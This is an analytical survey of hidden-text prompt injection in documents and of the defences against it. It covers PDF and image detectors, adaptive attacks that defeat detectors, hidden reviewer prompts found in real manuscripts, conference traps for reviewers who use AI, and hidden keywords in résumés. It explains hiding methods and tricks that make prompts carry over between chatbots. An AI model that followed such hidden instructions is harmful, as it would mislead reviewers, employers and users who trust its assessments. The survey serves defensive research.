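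The format does not fully determine what a person sees. For example, a Word paragraph might read "the contract is valid" while a floating text box contains the word "not". One program may place the box between "is" and "valid" and another may place it elsewhere, so two people can read opposite sentences in the same file. Prism sends such cases to a *render oracle*, which draws the document with two separate programs, has a vision-language model transcribe both images, and flags the passage if the transcripts disagree. The oracle decides only order and placement, not values, and one of the two drawing programs misreads the budget cell's number format.

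Prism corrected all five original attacks. Li then wrote 28 new files, seven for each of the four mechanisms that the static interpreter handles, with different wording, values and hiding places. The interpreter recovered the displayed content in all 28. The three models from the fixed-text experiment got all 84 answers wrong with the ordinary extraction and none wrong with Prism's text.

The new files are variations on known mechanisms, and the person who wrote the defence also wrote the tests. Even if the files had been a random sample of attacks, 28 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The interpreter also doesn't yet handle chart text and print headers in Excel, or the content of PowerPoint files, which account for ten of the 19 channels that add unseen text. Li tested the oracle on 26 slide layouts. It found the right order in all 14 that had a single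 correct one, including eight attacks, and flagged the one layout on which the drawing programs disagreed.

Prism can replace an application's extractor or check its output. In checking mode, it flagged five of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, and the files came from a software library's test collection rather than ordinary offices. In Li's own sample of ordinary spreadsheets, 7% displayed a value materially different from the stored one, which is the kind of mismatch the checker reports. Running the checker on that sample would give a more useful rate, and probably a higher one.

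The 2.6% false-alarm rate also comes from a setting that reduces protection. To avoid flagging benign slides with an odd internal order, the checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines. It therefore misses a reordering attack in which each text box forms its own line. Prism catches that attack only when it replaces the extractor, so its false-alarm rate and its success on all five attacks come from different modes.

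Processing time depends heavily on the type of file. The static interpreter takes about half a millisecond per document, markitdown takes 63 milliseconds, and the render oracle takes about 12 seconds. About 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contain text boxes or drawings that may need the oracle, so the average Word file would take roughly 2.5 seconds. Almost every presentation needs it. A 12-second delay might be acceptable for a contract under review, but indexing a million slide decks for search would take a lot of compute.

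Prism's static interpreter keeps text too small to see, because the file format treats half-point type as visible. In a separate test, Li found that such text also got past a version of the oracle that reads the text stored in a rendered PDF instead of the page image. Prism's actual oracle reads the image and might well miss such tiny letters, which would be the right result here, but Li has not tested this. The text may not reach the oracle anyway, because Prism sends a passage there only when its placement is uncertain. The placement of a tiny sentence in an ordinary paragraph is certain, so the sentence would probably go straight from the static interpreter to the model.

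## Tests of detectors and filters on attacks they were not built for

Prism works on the file, but other defences can act on the extracted text, the page image or the model. A defence that acts later can do less, because an earlier stage may have discarded the evidence it needs.

| Where the defence acts | Examples | Can respond to | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | PDF scanners, Prism | Invisible text, misleading fonts, stored values that differ from displayed ones | Noise in a scanned page |
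| Extracted text | Injection detectors, Unicode cleaning | Suspicious wording, look-alike letters | Whether a person could see the text; pixel noise |
| Page image | Compression, resizing, added noise | Pixel noise | Text that exists only in the file |
| Model | Training on attacked images or random token splits | Whatever reaches the model | Content that the pipeline dropped |

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) groups defences differently, by whether they retrain the model, update it during use, or change only its input or the features computed from that input.

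Many detectors look for hidden instructions. Li and Liu and Ming misled commercial products with files that contained false content but no instructions, so such a detector would have nothing to find in them.

### Hidden instructions in 29,322 PDFs

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested whether a detector works better if it examines a PDF before an extractor discards the file's structure. They generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 artificial documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these, 9,774 contain hidden instructions, for example in white type, in tiny type or off the page. The other 19,548 are harmless and include matched variants of the same documents, so that a detector can't succeed merely by recognising traces of the generating program.

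The table gives each detector's F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for 2,919 test files. A third of these contained instructions, so a detector that flagged every file would score 0.5.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the extracted text | 1.000 |
| Hybrid of file structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Decision trees on file structure | 0.651 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression on file structure | 0.502 |
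| PromptGuard on extracted text | 0.390 |

The perfect score is the least informative because the word-frequency model learned to recognise the fixed markers that the researchers had put around each hidden instruction to check their files. The researchers removed these markers from the text that the hybrid received.

PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught about a quarter of the injected files (recall 0.252). But it had never trained on these files, while the hybrid had trained on 23,766 from the same generator, so the gap between them overstates the value of file structure. Structure alone gave 0.651 at best, so much of the hybrid's performance must come from the text. A text-only model trained on the cleaned text would show how much the structure adds, but the researchers don't report one.

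The hybrid missed two of 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms. On the subset of injected files and their matches, it was 95.9% accurate, or about 80 errors. Nearly all the false alarms must therefore have been on the 973 matched files, a rate of 8%, rather than on the other harmless files. The hybrid also scored every injected file higher than its match, but a company screening its incoming mail has no matched copies for comparison.

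The hybrid did much worse on some attacks left out of its training. On acrostics, which spell out a message with the initial letters of a text, it ranked the injected file above its match in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. On another unseen family, microglyph steganography, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 because its threshold was in the wrong place. The study did not include scanned pages, files from real offices or attackers who adapt to the detector.

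### Comparing the text with the page

PhantomLint (Murray, 2025) needs no examples of how attackers hide text. It searches each block of extracted text for wording similar to ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. If it finds any, it renders that part of the page, runs OCR on the image and lists the extracted words that OCR didn't find. It reports a hidden instruction when the missing words overlap with the suspicious wording.

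Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. The tool found the hidden instructions in all 26 files Murray made, which used methods ranging from white text to altered fonts. It also found them in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, and did not flag six whose instructions were visible. However, Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for known phrases, some of which closely match the tool's own list. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the tool would find instructions worded differently.

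The remaining 3,257 documents were papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. PhantomLint flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of 0.092%. OCR had misread non-English letters in two of them and very small print in the third.

The rate is this low partly because PhantomLint's phrase search skips text that doesn't resemble an instruction. Liu and Ming's scanner, which has no such filter, reported font findings in about 7% of academic papers. But PhantomLint would also skip a false invoice total, because it doesn't resemble an instruction, and so wouldn't compare it with the page. Without the phrase search, PhantomLint could catch the total, but it would have to run OCR on every block and could raise a false alarm at every OCR error.

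The result also depends on PyMuPDF, which PhantomLint uses both to extract a PDF's text and to render its pages. PyMuPDF may return different text from what a company's own extractor passes to the model. Liu and Ming found such differences among LangChain's PDF loaders. PyMuPDF also ignores text in switched-off layers unless another program turns the layers on first.

The OCR engine, Tesseract, causes the opposite problem, because it can read off-white text that a person would not see on a white page. PhantomLint would then treat the text as visible, so Murray blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. Another engine might need a different amount of blur. The checks averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference.

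### Text detectors moved from prompts to documents

PromptGuard's low recall on PDFs fits a wider pattern. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of each of several detectors to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text. The document tests used hijacks, which are instructions placed at the end of an email or table to change what the model does, such as making it answer in another language. The first three detectors in the table are small classifiers, and the fourth is a general language model that Biswas asked to judge each input.

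| Detector | Jailbreak prompts missed | Hijacks in documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 8.1% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on prompts, ProtectAI-v2 flagged nearly 40% of harmless documents. It flagged harmless documents more often than hijacked ones, and no threshold would make it useful here. The Qwen judge has a milder problem, because it scored a hijacked document higher than a harmless one about 91% of the time. With a threshold chosen on documents, it could catch many more hijacked documents.

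ProtectAI-v2 seems less likely to flag instructions when the surrounding text is ordinary. It gave a set of instructions an average attack score of 0.600 inside meaningless padding and 0.007 inside a coherent document of the same length. Biswas also cut the inputs to 512 tokens, so some instructions at the end of long documents may never have reached the classifiers. Truncation can't be the main cause of the misses, because the larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of scams and misinformation in the same position.

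### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

These tests all used fixed attacks, and a defence can block every one of them while leaving the model as easy to fool as before. With image attacks, a common reason is gradient masking. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Pixels at 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction in which to change the pixel. But a pixel at 113 becomes 128, and the model is still sensitive to that larger change even though the gradient doesn't reflect it.

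An attacker can get round this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then testing the result with rounding in place. Han and colleagues used this kind of approximation for steps in the models' own preprocessing that have no usable gradient. Transfer results can sometimes reveal masking. A direct attack should have the advantage over attacks built on another model, so if it succeeds less often than they do, it probably lacks a usable gradient.

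The problem became well known through a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Image researchers learned to test each defence with attacks designed for it, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language model researchers have largely forgotten this lesson. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Among the detectors, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

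These attackers could try many versions and see the detector's confidence each time, which a supplier sending a single invoice could not do. However, anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard, practise on a private copy, and then use the finished document as a transfer attack on the company's system. Withstanding an automated attack also doesn't prove that a defence is safe. On a subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

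*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) likewise broke all eight defences it examined. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself also eventually failed. In the same study, ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. These attacks aimed to extract secrets, which the defender knows in advance. A company could similarly check an invoice's account number against its supplier records, but it has no such reference for checking the summary of an unfamiliar contract.

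### Filters for page images

The benefit of an image filter varies widely between attacks. Shrinking the page cut the success of Han and colleagues' watermark on Qwen by about three quarters. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested figures altered to raise the scores that AI reviewers give to papers. Resizing reduced the average gain only from 12.2 to 10.8 points, and adding JPEG compression afterwards reduced it to 8.9. The two studies used different images and measures of success, but a company that had tested resizing only on the watermark would greatly overestimate its protection against the altered figures.

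*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the attacks included. On 126 questions from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, accuracy with strong JPEG compression fell from 66.9% to 57.1% when the researchers added another attack to an existing bank. With milder compression, accuracy barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.1%. Testing against only the original bank had therefore overstated the advantage of strong compression.

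Random noise can also disrupt an attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added noise to attacked images before an ordinary version of LLaVA read them. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Accuracy rose from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. The noise did not protect the model against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

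### Vision encoders trained on attacked images

Malik and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP, with adversarially trained ones. The table shows caption scores on ordinary photographs, based on similarity to human-written captions, and TextVQA results with and without a strong white-box attack.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
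| CLIP (ordinary) | 121.3 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 39.0% | 16.4% |

Reading text suffers more than captioning. FARE's caption score was 10% lower than the ordinary encoder's, but its accuracy on text was 28% lower. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on attacked images throughout its initial training, lost much less. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also found that brief adversarial training at the end causes large losses on clean images, and that training on attacked images from the start avoids much of that loss. Under attack, even AdvXLCLIP-L answered only about one in six text questions correctly. FARE would have scored 11.1% under a weaker attack, making it look twice as robust.

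These encoders do not appear to have been tested on full document pages, and TextVQA is the nearest substitute. Image size is one obstacle, because the ordinary CLIP encoder in this study takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Ten-point type on an A4 page shrunk to that height would be 4 pixels high, and GPT-4o and Claude had great difficulty even at 6 pixels.

An adversarially trained encoder can protect more than one language model. AdvXLCLIP-L also outperformed FARE under attack in OpenFlamingo, which combines CLIP with a different language model. Moving a defence to another encoder takes more work. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) adapted a defence built for LLaVA to work on Qwen3-VL, which has a different type of encoder, by re-optimising it on 2,000 new attacked images.

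Encoders trained in similar ways can also share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that attacks built on ordinary CLIP succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on three adversarially trained encoders. Attacks built on FARE succeeded about 12% of the time on Sim-CLIP, and vice versa, which is nearly as high as the rate for attacks built directly on the target.

Training can instead target text that people can read but models can't, such as words blended into a picture. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on such text. The model's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 57.1% on the paper's own benchmark, but only from 13.3% to 17.1% on SmuggleBench, an earlier benchmark. The gap was widest for text hidden in AI-generated images. The trained model read 82.9% of it on the paper's benchmark, but only 8.2% in what looks like the corresponding SmuggleBench category.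 It also became slightly worse at low-contrast and tiny text on the paper's benchmark, and at handwriting on SmuggleBench.

### False alarms and lost text

If one in 1,000 of the files a company receives contains a hidden instruction, 100,000 files would include 100 attacks. A detector with an 8% false-alarm rate would catch at most those 100 and would also flag about 8,000 harmless files. At PhantomLint's false-alarm rate, about 92 harmless files would be flagged.

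A defence inside the model raises no alarms, but it may silently drop text. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), Hermon, Gupta and colleagues inserted questions into texts that a model had to translate, edit or search. For example, a model translating a contract should translate the sentence "Who pays for late delivery?", not answer it or leave it out. Ordinary attack success rates count an omission as a success for the defence, so the researchers measured both *security*, the share of cases in which the model didn't answer the question, and *fidelity*, the share in which it didn't omit it.

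SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injected instructions, raised the security of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.9% to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity from 92.3% to 73.9%. Llama 3.3 70B also reached 99.3% security, but its fidelity fell further, from 96.5% to 71.0%. A defence can therefore reduce fidelity more on one model than on another even when both reach the same measured security. These security figures come from fixed attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive search to raise attack success against a related defence, MetaSecAlign, from 2% to 96%.

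For defences that restrict what an agent can do, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks the user for approval. The table applies the same idea to document defences, listing what limits each one and the downsides of using it.

| Defence | Tied to | Measured cost |
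|---|---|---|
| Hybrid PDF detector | Attack families in its training data | False alarms on 8% of matched harmless files |
| PhantomLint | Its phrase list, renderer and OCR engine | False alarms on 0.09% of papers; 68 seconds per paper |
| Text detectors | Familiar wording, and a threshold set on one kind of text | False alarms on 0.1% to 40% of harmless documents |
| Resizing and compression | The attack, and the image size it was built for | Loss of fine print, which these tests did not measure |
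| FARE encoder | Models that can use that encoder | 28% of accuracy on text in photographs |
| SecAlign | The model it trained | 18 to 26 points of fidelity |

Combining defences that act in different places covers more kinds of perturbation, but adding more detectors of the same kind helps less. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also got past several detectors used together.

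## Peer review and hiring: hidden text in real use

Researchers made almost all the altered files tested so far, but authors and job applicants have also hidden text in real submissions. Peer review and hiring are both prone to this because a busy reviewer or recruiter may hand a long PDF to an AI system, and whoever wrote the PDF has a lot to gain from a favourable verdict.

### Eighteen manuscripts with hidden prompts

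In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers in Asia, North America and Europe had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, confirmed the report and counted 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. The instructions were in white text or microscopic type. In ten papers they requested only a positive review, in three a recommendation to accept, and in two both. In the other three they gave a detailed outline for the review, including the trivial weaknesses to mention.

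Lin searched for typical phrases, so the search would have missed prompts with unusual wording. Authors could also hide a prompt in the version they send to a conference and remove it before posting the paper. The 18 papers are therefore a minimum and don't show how common the practice is. Their prompts use only six different wordings, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another.

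One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the prompt as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin objects that a trap doesn't need to favour the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well, but every prompt Lin found would have helped the paper.

### Whether hidden prompts change a review

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) first checked which tools pass on hidden text. ChatGPT's web service and the extractor PyMuPDF passed on both white text and tiny text, while Gemini's web service passed on neither. Mistral OCR returned the hidden text when given the PDF, but not when given an image of the page.

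Keuper then had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Keuper put the injected sentence directly before the already extracted text, so this part of the study measures how well the injection works once it reaches the model. One version asked for high scores and another for low ones. The table shows the share of papers that each model rated "borderline accept" or better, and how often it gave a rating that doesn't exist on the conference's scale.

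| Model | No injection | Asked for high scores | Asked for low scores | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
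| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time. Most of the models accepted nearly everything even without the request for high scores, so that request could raise their acceptance rates only slightly. The request for low scores is a better test, and it cut five models' acceptance rates from at least 54% to zero.

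Neither request had much effect on the last three models, but these models also gave invalid ratings more than half the time, most often a 4. The attacks seem to have failed because the models couldn't do the task, which is one of the four reasons for a low attack success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave invalid ratings just as often as Llama, yet the request for low scores halved its acceptance rate, so attacks don't always fail on models that often give invalid ratings.

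The prompts found in real manuscripts may have been weaker than Keuper's. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, took five of these prompts, hid each in two rejected papers and uploaded the files to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. Across four review requests, with ten attempts each, the prompts had no measurable effect on the scores. GPT-4o's high scores for the unaltered papers, about 8 out of 10, don't fully explain this, because stronger prompts raised the scores to nearly 10. This study and Keuper's used different models, wordings and ways of inserting the text, so it isn't clear which of these accounts for their different results.

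### Prompts moved from one chatbot to another

Collu and colleagues wrote their own prompts to stop the chatbot from writing a review, to mark the review so that an author could recognise it as AI-written, or to raise the score. They added markup that imitates the start of a user's turn in a conversation.

| Effect of the prompt | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | 35% |
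| Cyrillic letters in the review | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Mention of an irrelevant theorem | 35% | 99% | 49% |
| Average score, before and after | 7.9 to 9.8 | 6.4 to 9.4 | 7.2 to 7.8 |

The GPT-4o results come from 26 rejected papers and the others from only two. On those two papers, GPT-4o mentioned the theorem in 35% of reviews, the same as its overall rate, so the choice of papers doesn't explain why o3 mentioned it almost every time. Collu and colleagues suggest that o3's longer reasoning makes it process the whole file more thoroughly, including the hidden text.

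The prompt for Cyrillic letters worked on GPT-4o at least 90% of the time with the markup, but almost never without it on the same two papers. Markup written for OpenAI's models did poorly on Gemini and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers then wrote a new prompt based on the published instructions for an earlier Claude model. It stopped the review in all 40 attempts, which showed that Claude's apparent resistance had come from a poor match between the attack and the model.

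An attacker who doesn't know which chatbot a reviewer uses can hide a version of the prompt for each. A paper with all three versions stopped the review every time on GPT-4o and Claude, and 43% of the time on Gemini. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes another option, an attack that automatically improves a hidden prompt through repeated trials on a substitute reviewer. *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on catching AI-written reviews, reports that such prompts transferred partially between models.

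Changing the parser gave no protection in one small test. ChatPDF uses its own parser and sends the extracted text to OpenAI's models. The blocking and Cyrillic prompts worked on every upload, and the theorem prompt worked on five of six.

Gemini evidently received the hidden text in these tests, which ran from March to August 2025, but Keuper's study, published that September, found that Gemini's web service did not. Google may have changed how the service reads PDFs, or the service may treat some files differently. If Google changed it, the Gemini results above were out of date within months.

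### Attacks through text and figures

*PaperGuard*, the benchmark in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, covers 1,136 papers from machine learning and other sciences. For the text attacks, the researchers put one of 12 kinds of instruction at the beginning or end of a paper. They counted an attack as successful if the overall score, out of 10, rose by at least one point. The last column shows the average rise in the total of eight scores (maximum 80).

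| Model | Attack success | Rise in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 9.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 76% | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 74% | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 73% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 64% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 46% | 5.1 |

The three larger open models were easier to manipulate than the two with 8 billion parameters. But one of the smaller two, the DeepSeek model, produced a usable review only about 62% of the time. If the unusable reviews were all counted as failed attacks, the attack succeeded in about 74% of the usable ones, the same rate as for the larger models. In that case, a company that chose the DeepSeek model for its low attack success rate would get one that often fails to produce a usable review and is no harder to manipulate.

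The attacks worked mainly by reducing criticism. Mistral's reviews had 3.3 fewer negative remarks on average but gained no positive ones, so a reader looking for suspicious praise might miss the manipulation.

Faint noise in a figure had effects of a similar size. It raised the total score by 9 to 14 points on three open vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters, with no change to the text. The researchers had full access to each model and built the attacks directly on it, so the results don't show whether the same figure would raise the score on another model.

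The benchmark's own defence splits a paper into passages and figures, selects those most similar to known attacks, and uses a language model to check whether each selected item contains an instruction. The researchers compared it with a language model that judged the whole paper and with a classifier that reduced each paper to a few summary vectors.

| Defence | Text attacks caught | Clean papers flagged, text test | Figure attacks caught |
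|---|---|---|---|
| Search by passage and figure | 92.9% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Classifier on summary vectors | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The search's false-alarm rate for figures is unclear. The researchers report it as 0.10 and call it near zero, but 1.00 means 100% in the same column, so 0.10 would mean 10%. At that rate, a conference would wrongly suspect one honest author in ten.

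The search also caught all 17 of Lin's papers whose source files were available, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, caught 11. But those papers contain at most six different wordings between them, and the search detects text that resembles known attacks, so this is a weak test of whether it can catch new attacks. GPT-4o flagged no clean papers here, whereas the language-model judge in the main test flagged every clean paper, so the false-alarm rate of such a judge evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

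### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

Conference organisers can use the same technique against reviewers. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the ICML 2026 chairs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) report that they hid text in every submitted PDF instructing any language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They then acted only on reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models.

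They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and a person checked each one. Authors who submit to ICML designate someone to review other papers in return for having their own considered. The conference rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers, 398 people in all, had broken the rule. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false accusation from a coincidental match at 0.0001.

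These reviews are the strongest evidence of success in real use, because each shows that hidden text reached a model and changed what it wrote. But adding two harmless phrases is easier than reversing a verdict, so the result doesn't show that authors' prompts worked equally well. It also doesn't show how many reviewers broke the rule, because the trap was public for most of the review period and anyone could escape it by rewording the output. In the chairs' tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The chairs suspect that the rate depended partly on the method a model selected for reading the PDF.

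In *IntraGuard*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a trap depends on the chatbot. They hid prompts in 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals and uploaded the papers through the chatbots' websites between January and March 2026. Some prompts told the chatbot to refuse or give a warning, and others told it to include two marker phrases. The researchers used three hiding methods: invisible text beneath ordinary lines, replacement text attached to a page header or similar element, and replacement text attached to tiny blanks scattered over the page.

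| Chatbot and model | Beneath lines: refusal or warning | Beneath lines: markers | Header: markers | Scattered: markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 98% | 33% | 8% |
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3.5-Plus | 91% | 100% | 22% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 | 60% | 100% | 99% | 45% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 | 40% | 42% | 52% | 32% |
| SuperGrok, Grok 4.1 | 62% | 78% | 75% | 76% |
| Kimi, K2.5 | 97% | 92% | 13% | 63% |
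| Doubao, Seed 2.0 | 85% | 82% | 83% | 89% |

A conference that tested the header method only on GPT-5.1 would expect to catch nearly every reviewer who used AI, but it would catch few who used Kimi. The scattered version often worked on Kimi, so Kimi can read replacement text and may be discarding headers. Older hiding methods also failed on particular services. Fully transparent text never worked on Doubao, and text placed off the page never worked on Qwen Chat.

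Ma and colleagues attribute the variation partly to parsing and partly to the models. The drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is the best sign of a model effect. In its replies, GPT-5.2 described the hidden instructions as malicious and refused to follow them, so the text had reached the model in those cases. OpenAI may also have changed its parser between the two versions, which could account for some of the drop.

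A chatbot that removes or rejects hidden instructions protects honest users from dishonest authors, but it also makes it harder for conferences to catch reviewers who break the rules by using one. Reviewers can also evade the hidden markers by asking the chatbot to rephrase its review, which on Doubao cut detection from 9 or 10 papers out of 12 to 1 or 2.

The choice of phrases affects the risk of false accusations. Ma and colleagues' main markers were "In summary" and "Specifically", which appeared together in 0.05% of 90,034 reviews from ICLR 2026. A conference using these markers would therefore have flagged about 45 reviews even without any hidden prompt. ICML's random pairs appear together by chance far less often.

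### Hidden keywords in 196,682 résumés

Job applicants hide text too, but they seldom hide instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,682 résumés dated July 2019 to December 2025 from hireEZ, a recruiting software company.

Their first detector looks for text that is smaller than 4 points, is close to the background colour or leaves almost no ink on the rendered page. GPT-5 then classifies each hidden passage as attempted manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The second detector gives GPT-5 the page images and the extracted text, and prompts it to find text that is missing from the images. The researchers compared the two on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

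| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues used only the first detector for the whole collection because it costs less than a hundredth as much. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. They call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't fully support that. About 14% of the first detector's findings were false alarms, which would reduce 2,030 to roughly 1,750. The detector could also have missed many cases. The checks found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among all unflagged résumés, which would be more than the detector found in total. One per cent is a reasonable estimate of how many résumés contain hidden text that this detector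 can find, and the true figure could be higher or slightly lower.

Most of the flagged résumés (90.5% in a set of recent applications and 95.7% in a set covering the whole period) contained only hidden *data*, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement. That leaves about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or one in 1,400. None used the strings of apparent nonsense that automated attacks tend to produce.

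Many of the applicants were probably not targeting language models. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the longer-running set already contained hidden text, which would mostly have served to fool keyword searches at the time. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

Detectors that look for instructions are of little use against hidden keywords, because a list of programming languages, for example, is normal in a résumé and is suspicious only when it is invisible. In a test set of 10,000 résumés, PromptGuard caught five of the 100 that contained hidden text. DataSentinel, another general detector, caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the harmless résumés.

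The 1% figure measures how often people try, not how often they succeed, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the researchers deliberately ran no attacks on live screening systems. The hidden text may have had no effect if an extractor dropped it, the screening software ignored it, or the applicant had listed the same skills visibly. Even with hiring decisions, comparing applicants who hid text with those who didn't would be misleading, since the two groups could differ in experience or profession. A fair test would compare the same résumé with and without the hidden text.

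### Ten injections against a résumé screener

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Akdemir and Levy from the job site Indeed, tests prompt injections against their system for labelling how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 for no evidence to 4. They wrote ten injections, ranging from emotional appeals to a claim that the chief executive had already approved the candidate, and inserted each one three times into the résumé's text. They tested the injections on five OpenAI models with 24 set-ups, which varied the résumé's position in the prompt, the warnings to the model and the answer format.

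An injection counted as successful if it significantly reduced the number of zeros across 485 criteria, so the percentages below are shares of experiments, not of applicants who would have benefited. The last two columns give the share of the ten injections that succeeded with each model's best and worst set-up.

| Model | Success over all set-ups | Best set-up | Worst set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
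| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

Within the GPT-4.1 family, the largest model resisted best, whereas in PaperGuard the larger open models were easier to manipulate. Greater ability may also help a model recognise that a hidden instruction doesn't belong in the document. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 68% of the time on papers in PaperGuard and 9.6% of the time on résumés in Akdemir and Levy's study. These rates can't be compared directly, because most of Akdemir and Levy's set-ups included warnings and their definition of success was stricter.

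The best set-up put the résumé in the user's message, wrapped it in tags that marked it as untrusted, and told the model that an attack had been detected in it. This cut the attack success rate across all five models to 4%, compared with about 50% for the set-ups with neither tags nor warnings, and the remaining successes were all on GPT-4.1 nano. Every résumé carried the warning, even if it contained no attack, and o4-mini sometimes refused to answer when given the warning. Akdemir and Levy left the effect on the general quality of the labels to future work.

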